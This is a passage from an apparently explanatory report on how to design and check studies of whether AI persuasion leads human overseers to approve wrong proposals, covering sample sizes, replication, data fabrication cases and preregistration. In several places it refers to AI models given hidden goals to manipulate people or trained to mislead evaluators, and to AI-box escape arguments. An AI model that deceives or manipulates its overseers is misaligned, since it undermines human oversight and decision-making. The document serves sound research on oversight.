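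*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) avoided the problem by scoring persuasion toward right and wrong answers separately. People who met a persuader did better on a quiz than people who took it alone when the persuader argued for right answers, and worse when the persuader argued for wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced larger gains and larger losses than the human persuaders did. Jones and colleagues found no advantage for the truth on questions about which students were unsure. In their first experiment, the AI persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, but the difference was not significant.

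### Choosing what to compare against

The simplest comparison is with an overseer who decides without any AI. The difference is the whole effect of adding the AI, including any facts it supplied and any extra thinking it prompted. The comparison group should have the same time for a second look, because a second look alone can change answers. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that six of the 23 answers that changed from right to wrong did so even though the AI had given the right answer. Some researchers have the comparison group chat with an AI about something irrelevant, so that the difference excludes the effect of merely using a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral, non-political topic in 2026, and Hewitt and colleagues used travel.

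A study can isolate the effect of conversation by comparing it with static text that makes the same case as the AI. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a line stating the AI's answer. On the last question, the line persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The 25-point difference combines the effect of hearing reasons with the effect of being able to talk back, because the line gave no reasons. Having another group read the arguments from somebody else's conversation would have separated the two effects.

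Comparing a misleading AI with an honest one, which gives its best assessment and admits its doubts, shows how much worse off people are with the misleading adviser. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that made nearly this comparison. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice on six cases, and half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. But the trial had no arm without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and physicians working alone might also have scored 73%.

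The most informative comparison for a claim about persuasion is between an AI with the goal of getting its wrong proposals approved and the same AI presenting the same proposals without that goal. The AI has the same knowledge and fluency in both conditions, so only its goal differs. Wen and colleagues came close to this comparison by testing one model before and after training. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a hidden goal in both AI arms, so comparing those arms measures the effect of the instruction to manipulate but not the effect of having a goal.

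An AI will still have some influence without a persuasive goal. Hewitt and colleagues asked people to treat the AI as a discussion partner and did not give it the goal of persuading them, but the participants' views still changed. A team that can run two comparison arms should probably include one with an AI that has no persuasive goal and one without AI. The first would show what the persuasive goal adds, and the second would show whether the overseer would have been better off alone.

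### How many overseers a study needs

Suppose overseers approve 20% of wrong proposals in the comparison arm, and researchers want to detect a rise to 30%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each overseer makes one decision, the number needed in each arm is roughly

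$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. With 30 overseers in each arm, the smallest rise the study could reliably detect is from 20% to about 53%, so it could easily miss an AI that doubled the number of wrong approvals.

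Professionals are expensive, so researchers usually ask each of them for many decisions. This helps less than it seems to, because some people are more lenient than others and a lenient person's decisions resemble each other. If *k* overseers each judge *m* wrong proposals, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is *ρ*, their decisions are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

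independent ones. Thirty overseers making 20 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.2, give 600/4.8 = 125. Adding more decisions soon stops helping, since the value can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, which is 150 here. Thirty overseers per arm could work through wrong proposals for a year and still fall short of 290.

The table shows some ways of spending the effort, all starting from a wrong-approval rate of 20% and assuming a correlation of 0.2.

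| Design | Worth, in independent decisions per arm | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 overseers per arm, 1 wrong proposal each | 30 | to about 53% |
| 30 overseers per arm, 20 wrong proposals each | 125 | to about 36% |
| 70 overseers per arm, 20 wrong proposals each | 292 | to about 30% |
| 30 overseers in total, 10 wrong proposals in each arm | 375 | to about 29% |

In the last design, each overseer works under both conditions, so differences in leniency cancel out and the value becomes *km*/(1 − *ρ*), where *m* is the number of proposals in one arm. The calculation assumes that the AI affects everyone about equally and that nothing carries over from one condition to the next. The second assumption is doubtful for persuasion. An overseer who catches the AI misleading her will judge its later proposals differently, and students who received feedback in the study by Jones and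 colleagues changed their behaviour within five questions. Separate groups avoid this carryover but need a larger sample.

The correlation is also a guess until someone measures it. At 0.05, the 600 decisions would be equivalent to about 308 independent ones, and at 0.4 to only about 70, so a small pilot study to measure it is worthwhile. Only wrong proposals count towards *m*. If two proposals in every twenty are wrong, which may already be more than in real work, thirty overseers provide 60 relevant decisions, equivalent to 50 independent ones. Planting more errors would make the study more sensitive, but it would also give the overseers more reason for suspicion than they have at work.

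Finally, if every overseer sees the same few wrong proposals, one unusually convincing proposal can produce most of the effect. Adding more overseers would not fix that, so the study also needs a varied set of proposals and an analysis that allows for differences between them.

### When one success is enough

The AI-box defenders' point about counterexamples also applies to overseers, but a real case of persuasion is harder to recognise among them. A gatekeeper determined to keep the AI in the box will hardly ever release it by accident, whereas overseers sometimes approve wrong proposals without being persuaded. If they approve 20% of wrong proposals this way, thirty overseers who each review one will approve about six.

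If overseers wrongly approve 20% of requests without persuasion and 30% with it, a wrong approval is only 1.5 times as likely with persuasion, so a single one is weak evidence that the AI caused it. If the rates were 0.1% and 10%, it would be 100 times as likely. A single wrong approval is therefore strong evidence only when overseers almost never make that mistake without persuasion, and researchers need a comparison group to establish that. They should also record the overseer's decision before the conversation and report every attempt, because even with an accident rate of 1%, fifty attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong approval that the AI didn't cause.

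Even a genuine success doesn't show how often the AI would succeed again, and an organisation needs to know that when it decides how many people must sign off on something. Failures are even weaker evidence. If thirty overseers all hold out, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 independent attempts without a success.

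## What has gone wrong in published persuasion research, and how was it found out?

A study with a sensible comparison group and plenty of participants can still report something untrue. Two of the best-known persuasion experiments of the past dozen years, both published in *Science*, had serious faults in their data. The journal retracted one, on door-to-door canvassing, after its lead author could not produce the original survey answers. The other, on a chatbot called DebunkBot, needed a corrected dataset, although its main finding has held up so far. In both cases the faults were in the participants' numerical answers and how the researchers handled them, not in the conversations.

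### How often findings survive a second try

Persuasion research is a small part of psychology and political science, so the record of those fields is a reasonable place to start. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 scientists, published the most famous estimate of how often published findings replicate. Its teams consulted the original researchers, then used the original materials to rerun 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals (Fabry and Fischer 2015, *Replication*). Of the original experiments, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one, and the effects were about half as large.

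A larger project, SCORE, has since found a slightly higher replication rate. It was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the project's replication tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new result was statistically significant in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% if every paper counts equally. In about one paper in ten, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

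The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the originals. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other, so the typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation in the originals and about 1% in the replications.

Estimated effects should shrink somewhat in later studies even if everybody is honest. Suppose a chatbot really moves people by 2 percentage points, and a study measures this with a standard error of 1.5. The estimate is significant only if it reaches 1.96 × 1.5, or about 2.9 points, so every study of this size that finds the effect overstates it by nearly half or more. With a standard error of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1 point, so studies will nearly always detect the effect without needing to overstate it. The largest AI persuasion experiments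 measure their main effects precisely enough to largely avoid this problem, but often not their finer comparisons, such as which persuasion strategy works best on whom.

A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. The second team may have changed something that mattered, or got a different result by chance. The SCORE researchers applied 13 definitions of success to their results and got success rates from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied how those definitions behave at the sample sizes typical of SCORE, and concluded that one original and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether the replication succeeded. All the papers in SCORE's sample date from 2018 or earlier, so the results don't directly show how well experiments with modern chatbots would replicate.

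### Why a significant result can be wrong

Imagine that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 50% power, so they detect 50 of the true ones. With the usual 5% rate of false positives, they also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 95 significant results, 50 are right, which is 53%. In general, if a proportion *π* of the hypotheses is true and *α* is the false-positive rate,

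$$\text{share of significant results that are right} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

The false positive rate rises if the researchers analyze the data in several ways. They might try the result with and without the people who answered too quickly, or look at three outcomes and report only the one that changed. Four independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 19% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). Attempts on the same data usually overlap, so it takes more than four to reach that rate, but 20% is plausible. At 20%, there would be 180 false positives alongside the 50 true ones, and only 22% of the significant results would be right.

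| Hypotheses that are true | Power | False-positive rate | Significant results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The calculation is slightly unfair to researchers who try several analyses, because doing so also helps them detect real effects. If their power rose from 50% to 70%, the second row would become 28%. It would also be a mistake to apply one discount to a whole paper, because its claims can belong in different rows. The claim that a persuasive chatbot moves opinions more than no chatbot was plausible before anybody tested it, and the large experiments had ample power, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. A claim that one rhetorical device out of 27 works especially well on one kind of voter belongs near the top.

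*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another part of SCORE, provides good evidence that the choice of analysis matters this much. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims, one per study. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result. More of them, 74%, reached the same conclusion as the original, while 24% found no effect or nothing definite and 2% found the opposite. Still, a researcher who badly wanted a particular answer would have had a fair number of defensible ways to reach it, and committing to one analysis in advance rules out most of them.

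Unpublished failures make the problem worse. If the researchers in the example published everything, fewer than one result in ten would be significant. But the SCORE team found that 2,747 of the 3,066 results (90%) in a sample of 200 papers were significant. This is probably partly because social scientists tend to test things they already have excellent reason to believe, and partly because many nonsignificant results are never published.

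One can also run the calculation backwards, from how often findings replicate to how many were right in the first place. Suppose that a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of producing a false one in the original direction. If *q* is the share of original findings that were right, then the Open Science Collaboration's result implies

$$0.9q + 0.025(1-q) = 0.36$$

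so *q* is about 38%. But if the real effects were much smaller than the originals had suggested, the replications would have missed more of them. With a 60% chance of detection, *q* rises to 58%. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* uses the same 36% for a similar purpose. The honest summary is that somewhere around half of those published findings were true, with a wide margin on either side.

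Mistakes can hide real effects as well as produce false ones. In a preregistered meta-analysis of 75 studies, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science did not, on average, succeed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed that null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and concluded that corrections do work.

### Getting the reported numbers from the same data

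Replication needs new participants and sometimes years. Reproduction needs only the data, and one might expect it to succeed every time. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors of only 24%. For some of the others they rebuilt the dataset from its original sources, such as public surveys. They called a paper precisely reproducible if every statistic they checked matched, and approximately reproducible if the numbers came within 15%, with p-values (the usual measure of significance) within 0.05. The accepted manuscript gives these rates:

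| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Only the original sources | 11% | 38% |

Authors who share their code may be more careful to begin with, so the table does not prove that sharing code leads to better results. There is still reason to think it helps, because working code has to include every decision about whom to exclude and how to combine answers, and a methods section rarely does.

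An earlier study, *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, found a similar pattern in 25 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*, all of which had earned a badge for open data. At first, 16 of them contained at least one number that was off by more than 10%. The original authors helped resolve six of these cases. The other ten articles still did not fully reproduce, mostly because their authors had described the analysis unclearly, but none of the original conclusions appeared to be affected. So when a published number can't be reproduced from the published data, the most likely explanation is sloppy reporting, and the finding usually holds, though the canvassing study was an exception.

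### The canvassing study

In December 2014, *Science* published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that a doorstep conversation of about twenty minutes made Californian voters more favourable to same-sex marriage. The change reportedly lasted nine months if the canvasser was gay. Most earlier research had found that campaigns barely change people's views, and the result got much attention.

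David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists, admired the study and wanted to extend it. Far fewer people responded to their pilot survey than LaCour had reported for his. They contacted the survey company they believed he had used to learn how he had got so many responses, and the company said it had no knowledge of the project.

With Peter Aronow, a statistician and political scientist at Yale, they then examined the data LaCour had posted. They published *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* on 19 May 2015. The voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. Their first ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, which is odd for a sample of voters from one part of one state. The later ratings were odder still. People are erratic when they answer such questions twice, and some jump from one end of the scale to the other.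 In LaCour's file, the later answers differed from the first by small amounts that followed a bell curve almost perfectly, as they would if someone had added computer-generated random noise to the first answers.

*Science* retracted the paper on 28 May at Green's request. The journal said that LaCour had misreported how he paid participants and who funded the work, and that he could not produce the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. He denied inventing the results and said he had deleted the raw data to protect participants' confidentiality. Protecting participants is a proper aim, but deleting the only record left him unable to answer the charge. If an independent archive had held a sealed copy, someone could have confirmed that the answers existed while keeping them confidential.

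The detail in the data file exposed the fabrication. The file contained thousands of individual ratings over several surveys, and it is difficult to invent that many ratings that look like real people's answers. A table of group averages would have shown an impressive effect and nothing suspicious. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the problem either, because results from invented data can reproduce perfectly.

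Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment, published in 2016 as *Durably reducing transphobia*. In Miami, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too, which is evidence against the claim in LaCour and Green's retracted paper that lasting change depends on who the canvasser is. The idea behind that paper turned out to be partly right, but the paper is not evidence for anything.

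A journal can retract a paper because its data are unavailable, even when nobody has shown that a result is false. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association's journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a survey paper on how using generative AI affects people's confidence in work tasks. By September the journal had retracted it because the sole author refused to show the data even to the editors (Retraction Watch, *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, 2026).

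### DebunkBot

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Participants rated their belief in a theory from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or, in the control group, chatted about something unrelated. The study had 2,190 American participants, according to *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a Science Media Centre briefing for journalists. Belief fell by 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 typically ended at about 64, and the change lasted at least two months.

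In February 2026 the paper won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. By May its authors had told the journal that some of it was wrong, and in June *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal looks into a problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, someone had told the authors that some of the published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. The authors investigated and found that the code screened participants by different rules from those described in the paper, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public file.

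Changing a screening rule that is applied before people are assigned to groups only changes whom the result is about. But if researchers exclude people after assignment, for a reason that the conversation could have influenced, the groups may no longer be comparable. Suppose a study dropped everyone who quit halfway. The most stubborn believers might be the first to quit when an AI contradicts them, and the average among those who stayed would then overstate how persuasive the AI was.

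On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data. After screening, the two studies had 748 and 1,346 participants, 2,094 in total. The main analyses cover the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The change in the sample was too small to overturn the result by itself. The sample reported in the abstract fell by 146 people, or 7%. Even if all 146 had been in the original analysis and had not changed their minds at all, including them would lower an average reduction of 20% only to 18.7%.

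One secondary analysis is now narrower, because the figures on whether people intended to join a protest come from only the last of the three survey waves. The new release also adds a table that tracks every response through the screening and another that shows which attempt the researchers kept when a person had taken part more than once. A companion archive holds the code, corrected figures, replacement supplementary materials and a list of the changes, though the researchers withheld some participant details from the public files.

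Other experiments give more reason to believe the finding. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had obtained the same result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, found that the conversations work even when people believe they are talking with a human. The DebunkBot finding has therefore passed several tests of replication despite failing one of reproduction. The earlier results from SCORE and *Psychological Science* suggest that this combination is quite common, and replication is the more important test of the practical question, whether such conversations change minds.

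A large new dataset is not necessarily a replication, however. The researchers opened DebunkBot to the public on a website, which drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the people who finished a conversation there and allowed the use of their data. Belief fell for 61% of them, stayed the same for 23% and rose for 17%. But the website had no control group, and the visitors had chosen to test their beliefs against a bot with "debunk" in its name. A third of respondents also refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman remarked that people this suspicious are the ones a study of conspiracy beliefs most needs.

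Nyhan concluded that journals should rerun every analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting a paper. This would have taken perhaps a few days' work and probably caught the problems with DebunkBot in 2024, but it would not have caught the problems with the canvassing study.

### A filtering error at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind researchers made a similar but less serious mistake in their 2026 manipulation study. They filtered the data wrongly when correlating the manipulative cues their LLM judge had found with changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, and later published revised figures.

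To calculate such a correlation, researchers match the labels on the AI's replies with each participant's answers and use a filter to select which conversations to include. An error in the filter can change the result without being visible in the finished table, because a correlation from the wrong conversations looks just like one from the right ones. Outsiders could have found the error without reading any of the AI's replies if they had a file listing, for each conversation, the number of cues of each kind, the outcome, and whether it passed the filter.

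The researchers deserve credit for correcting the error publicly. But readers of the first version could not have noticed it, so they depended on a company's staff to check the staff's own study of the company's model.

The correction also leaves open whether the labels were right. The researchers tested their judge against people's labels for 499 of the model's replies, which came from simulated conversations and early versions of the experiments. They then used the judge on the conversations in the final experiment because they expected it to work equally well there. That expectation is reasonable, but testing it requires looking at some of the replies from the final experiment.

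### What only a transcript could reveal

The faults in these three papers could be found without reading any conversations. In the canvassing case, the doubtful part was the survey that was supposed to have measured the effect. Volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center really had gone door to door, and had recorded some of their talks with voters on video. A sceptic who watched those videos could have seen sincere people having moving conversations, and might have been falsely reassured.

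Transcripts still matter, because when they are closed, outsiders can't find the faults that only a transcript contains. The list of known faults would therefore look much like this one even if hidden faults were common. People who could read what an AI wrote have sometimes found a great deal. Chandna and colleagues, for example, began to doubt the study of misled evaluators because the trained model's answers were nearly all the same letter, which they couldn't have learned from even detailed approval rates.

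The DebunkBot paper also contains a claim of this kind. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and judged 99% of them true, a figure that the Science Media Centre passed on to journalists. That figure is much of the reason for regarding DebunkBot as honest persuasion, but the belief ratings can't confirm it. If the fact-checker had been too generous, or the sample unusual, the 20% drop in belief would be the same, but the chatbot would deserve a different description.

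Transcripts can also show whether participants took the exercise seriously. On the public website, Dollman found that many people's last message was a word or two, such as "ok" or "thanks". The most common pair of ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after it. Some of those people were presumably unmoved, and others were joking or clicking through. Someone has to read what they typed to tell them apart.

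The evidence a sceptic needs therefore depends on the claim. Checking how far people's answers moved requires the code and one row per participant, with their group, their answers before and after, and the reason for any exclusion. For a study of overseers, the equivalent is one row per decision, recording who made it, whether the proposal was wrong, which version of the AI argued for it, and whether the overseer approved. Somebody outside the team has to read at least a sample of the conversations to check whether the AI was truthful, manipulated anyone, or followed its instructions. Researchers who fear that their transcripts would teach manipulation have a reason to restrict access to the conversations, but not to withhold the row-level data, because a spreadsheet of approvals and exclusions doesn't teach anyone how to manipulate people.

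## What do preregistration and registered reports prevent?

Row-level data let outsiders rerun an analysis, but don't show how many other analyses the researchers tried and dropped. Preregistration and registered reports address this by fixing the plan before the data exist. A registered report is an article that a journal accepts on its question and method before anyone knows the results. The evidence is better for registered reports than for preregistration, though almost none of it comes from randomised trials. Neither practice can show that the data are genuine, because researchers could invent data that fit the plan.

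### How they work

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI makes overseers approve more wrong proposals. To preregister the study, the team writes a plan stating its hypothesis, whom it will recruit, what it will measure and how it will analyse the answers. It uploads the plan to a public registry, which dates it and keeps the original. The team then collects the data, runs the planned analysis and publishes the result with a list of any departures from the plan. Readers can compare the published study with the original plan.

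Readers who compare a preregistration with the finished paper might find that the team switched outcomes. For example, it may have planned to study approvals, seen that only the overseers' confidence changed, and written about confidence instead. Readers might also find a guess presented as a prediction, which is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). A team that notices older overseers giving in more often can easily write an introduction as if it had predicted this. But it can't test an idea on the same data it got the idea from, because different data would have led it to a different idea. Preregistration does less to prevent hidden null results. The registry entry shows that somebody planned a study, but nothing obliges the team to finish it or a journal to publish it.

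A registered report goes through peer review twice. At Stage 1, the team submits its question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes before the team runs the study. If they are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the article whatever the result, provided that the team follows the plan. After the study, the team submits the full article for Stage 2. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers then check that the hypotheses are unchanged, that the team followed the registered procedures, that the data passed quality checks agreed beforehand, and that any added analyses are justified. They may not reject the article because the result is dull, so the team has little reason to hide a null result or make it look positive.

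### What happens to the results

Psychology articles report support for their hypotheses suspiciously often. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and found that the data supported 96% of the hypotheses, compared with 44% in 71 registered reports.

The 96% is hard to explain innocently. If *π* is again the share of hypotheses that are true and *α* the false-positive rate, then

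$$\text{share of positive results} = \pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha$$

Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, they would need 96% power to get 96% positive results, and few studies have that much. In the registered reports, 44% of results were positive. Assuming 90% power and the usual 5% false-positive rate, the share of tested hypotheses that were true, *π*, is (0.44 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 46%, which is plausible for researchers who don't already know the answers.

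The format may not explain the whole gap, because nobody assigned authors to it at random. Researchers may save their riskiest ideas for a journal that will publish them whatever the results, and those who volunteer for extra scrutiny may be more careful anyway. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles* (2026) reports a similar gap in sport and exercise science, so the pattern isn't limited to psychology. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes an observational study in which reviewers rated registered reports above comparison articles on 19 criteria. Differences in who chooses the format, and for which ideas, could also explain part of both findings.

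*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been preregistered, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been preregistered, only 2 (8%) did.

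Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If the researchers had been free to choose which measure to count, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate. The range allows for overlap between these twelve and the two trials that succeeded on their declared measure.

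Other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, since about the same share of trials used a placebo before and after 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

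Preregistration without a journal's advance acceptance has a weaker record. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration stopped researchers from trying analyses until one was significant, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects. There was no detectable difference in either. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 people against 537, and larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives. But in that case the published effects should still have been smaller, and there was no clear sign that they were.

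Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found a modest difference between preregistered and other articles in sports science. Among articles from 2024 that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the preregistered articles and 57% of the others. The results did not support it at all in 28% of the preregistered articles and 15% of the others.

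Researchers have begun to run randomised trials. The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes one in which researchers who want early access to a large international survey are randomly assigned to write either a preregistration or a registered report. The trial can compare the two formats, but it has no group that does neither, so it cannot show whether preregistration is better than no preregistration. Another trial randomises whether authors get in-principle acceptance for the extra work that reviewers request. According to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and five of those manuscripts had reached a final decision. The main outcome is how long the decision takes, which is useful to editors but provides little evidence about whether the published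 findings are true.

### Plans that nobody reads

A preregistration restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did this for 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Two had followed their plans, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of the sample, had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Bennett and colleagues checked 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis and found that 93 had registered a different hypothesis or none. The University of Zurich's covert AI persuasion experiment on Reddit also departed from its registration.

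Departing from a plan is often the right thing to do. Bennett and colleagues had planned to double-check 10% of their articles. The two readers agreed on 96% of that sample, but that level of agreement could still have left dozens of errors among 2,006 articles. The team double-checked every article instead and disclosed the change in the paper, without which readers could not have judged it.

The most embarrassing case involved some of preregistration's leading advocates. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings from four laboratories had high replication rates. Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, was a co-author. The Center announced in *The reforms are working* that rigorous practices were "indeed associated with high replicability".

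The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer prompted an investigation that lasted more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the paper reported that its authors had preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title, and had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data. Hullman, whom the journal had asked to review the case, looked for the preregistrations that the paper reported for its pilot studies and found only a handful. Before publication, two peer reviewers had complained about missing detail on the pilots.

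The retraction shows that this paper was not good evidence that rigorous methods produce replicable findings, but it does not show that they fail to do so. The critics could show that a plan was missing because the project's files were public, but a reviewer could have made the same check before publication.

### Sixty chances to find something

AI persuasion studies involve more choices than most experiments. Suppose a team tests four models with five prompts each and records three outcomes: wrong approvals, confidence and time spent. Comparing each combination with the control group takes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 tests. If the AI has no effect at all and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

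$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

and the team should expect about three. Real tests overlap, because they share participants and a control group, so the true chance is lower. If the 60 tests were equivalent to 20 independent ones, it would be 64%. The team could divide the 5% threshold by 60 to compensate, but it would then need about 2.2 times as many overseers for the same power. For the earlier example of a rise in wrong approvals from 20% to 30%, that means about 650 per arm instead of 290. Naming one main comparison in advance is free.

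A model's name is often not precise enough for a registration. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The choice of which models to include can also change the result. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled all the models, persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Among models whose developers had done their own further training, there was no reliable relationship (0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9). Someone who wanted to claim that bigger models are more persuasive, or that they aren't, could have found a defensible analysis to support it.

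A registration also has to fix the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user never sees, because otherwise a team can rewrite it after every disappointing batch. It should say how many attempts the AI gets at each reply. In some conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues had the model generate at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This is a legitimate treatment, but it differs from sending the first reply. The registration should also say how refusals are handled. If the AI sometimes declines to argue for a wrong proposal and the team quietly restarts those conversations, the result applies only to conversations in which the AI agreed to help.

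Researchers need to set the stopping rule in advance because online data arrive within hours and it is tempting to keep checking the results. Testing for significance at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Researchers also need to set the exclusion rules in advance, because a conversation can affect who fails a later attention check.

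An LLM judge adds flexibility that an ordinary analysis plan doesn't cover, because the judge produces the data that the plan then analyses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Even researchers who chose reasonable settings in good faith and used the most capable models tested would reach the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one.

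Newer judges probably do better than 31%, since more accurate models made fewer such errors. But even the more accurate models still made them, and careful prompt-writing hardly helped. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the judge's settings and reporting every combination tried. They also found that using 100 human labels and no AI labels often protected best against false positives, with an error rate around 10%. Such a small sample will miss many real effects, so a team that wants to count rare manipulative statements can't just replace the judge with 100 human labels.

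### Reviewing a study before it is dangerous

Registered reports suit hazardous research unusually well because much of the review happens before any hazardous material exists. Stage 1 reviewers can judge the comparison group, the sample size and the planted errors without seeing any transcripts. They can also ask who will read the conversations, where the team will store them, and whether a less sensitive task would answer the same question. In *Let's Fund*, an appraisal of donations that supported the format, Hauke argues that review at this stage can also find safety failures in dangerous dual-use research. That is plausible, but Hauke is an advocate of the format, and reviewers who can spot a weak control group may still miss a hazard.

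The guarantee of publication also matters because null results are hard to publish, even though organisations that rely on overseers need to know if those overseers can resist an AI's persuasion. Researchers may want a particular result, too. A company testing its own model might prefer to find no effect, and a group that warns about AI might prefer a large one. In-principle acceptance makes it harder to withhold an unwelcome result or change the question afterwards, though it doesn't remove these interests.

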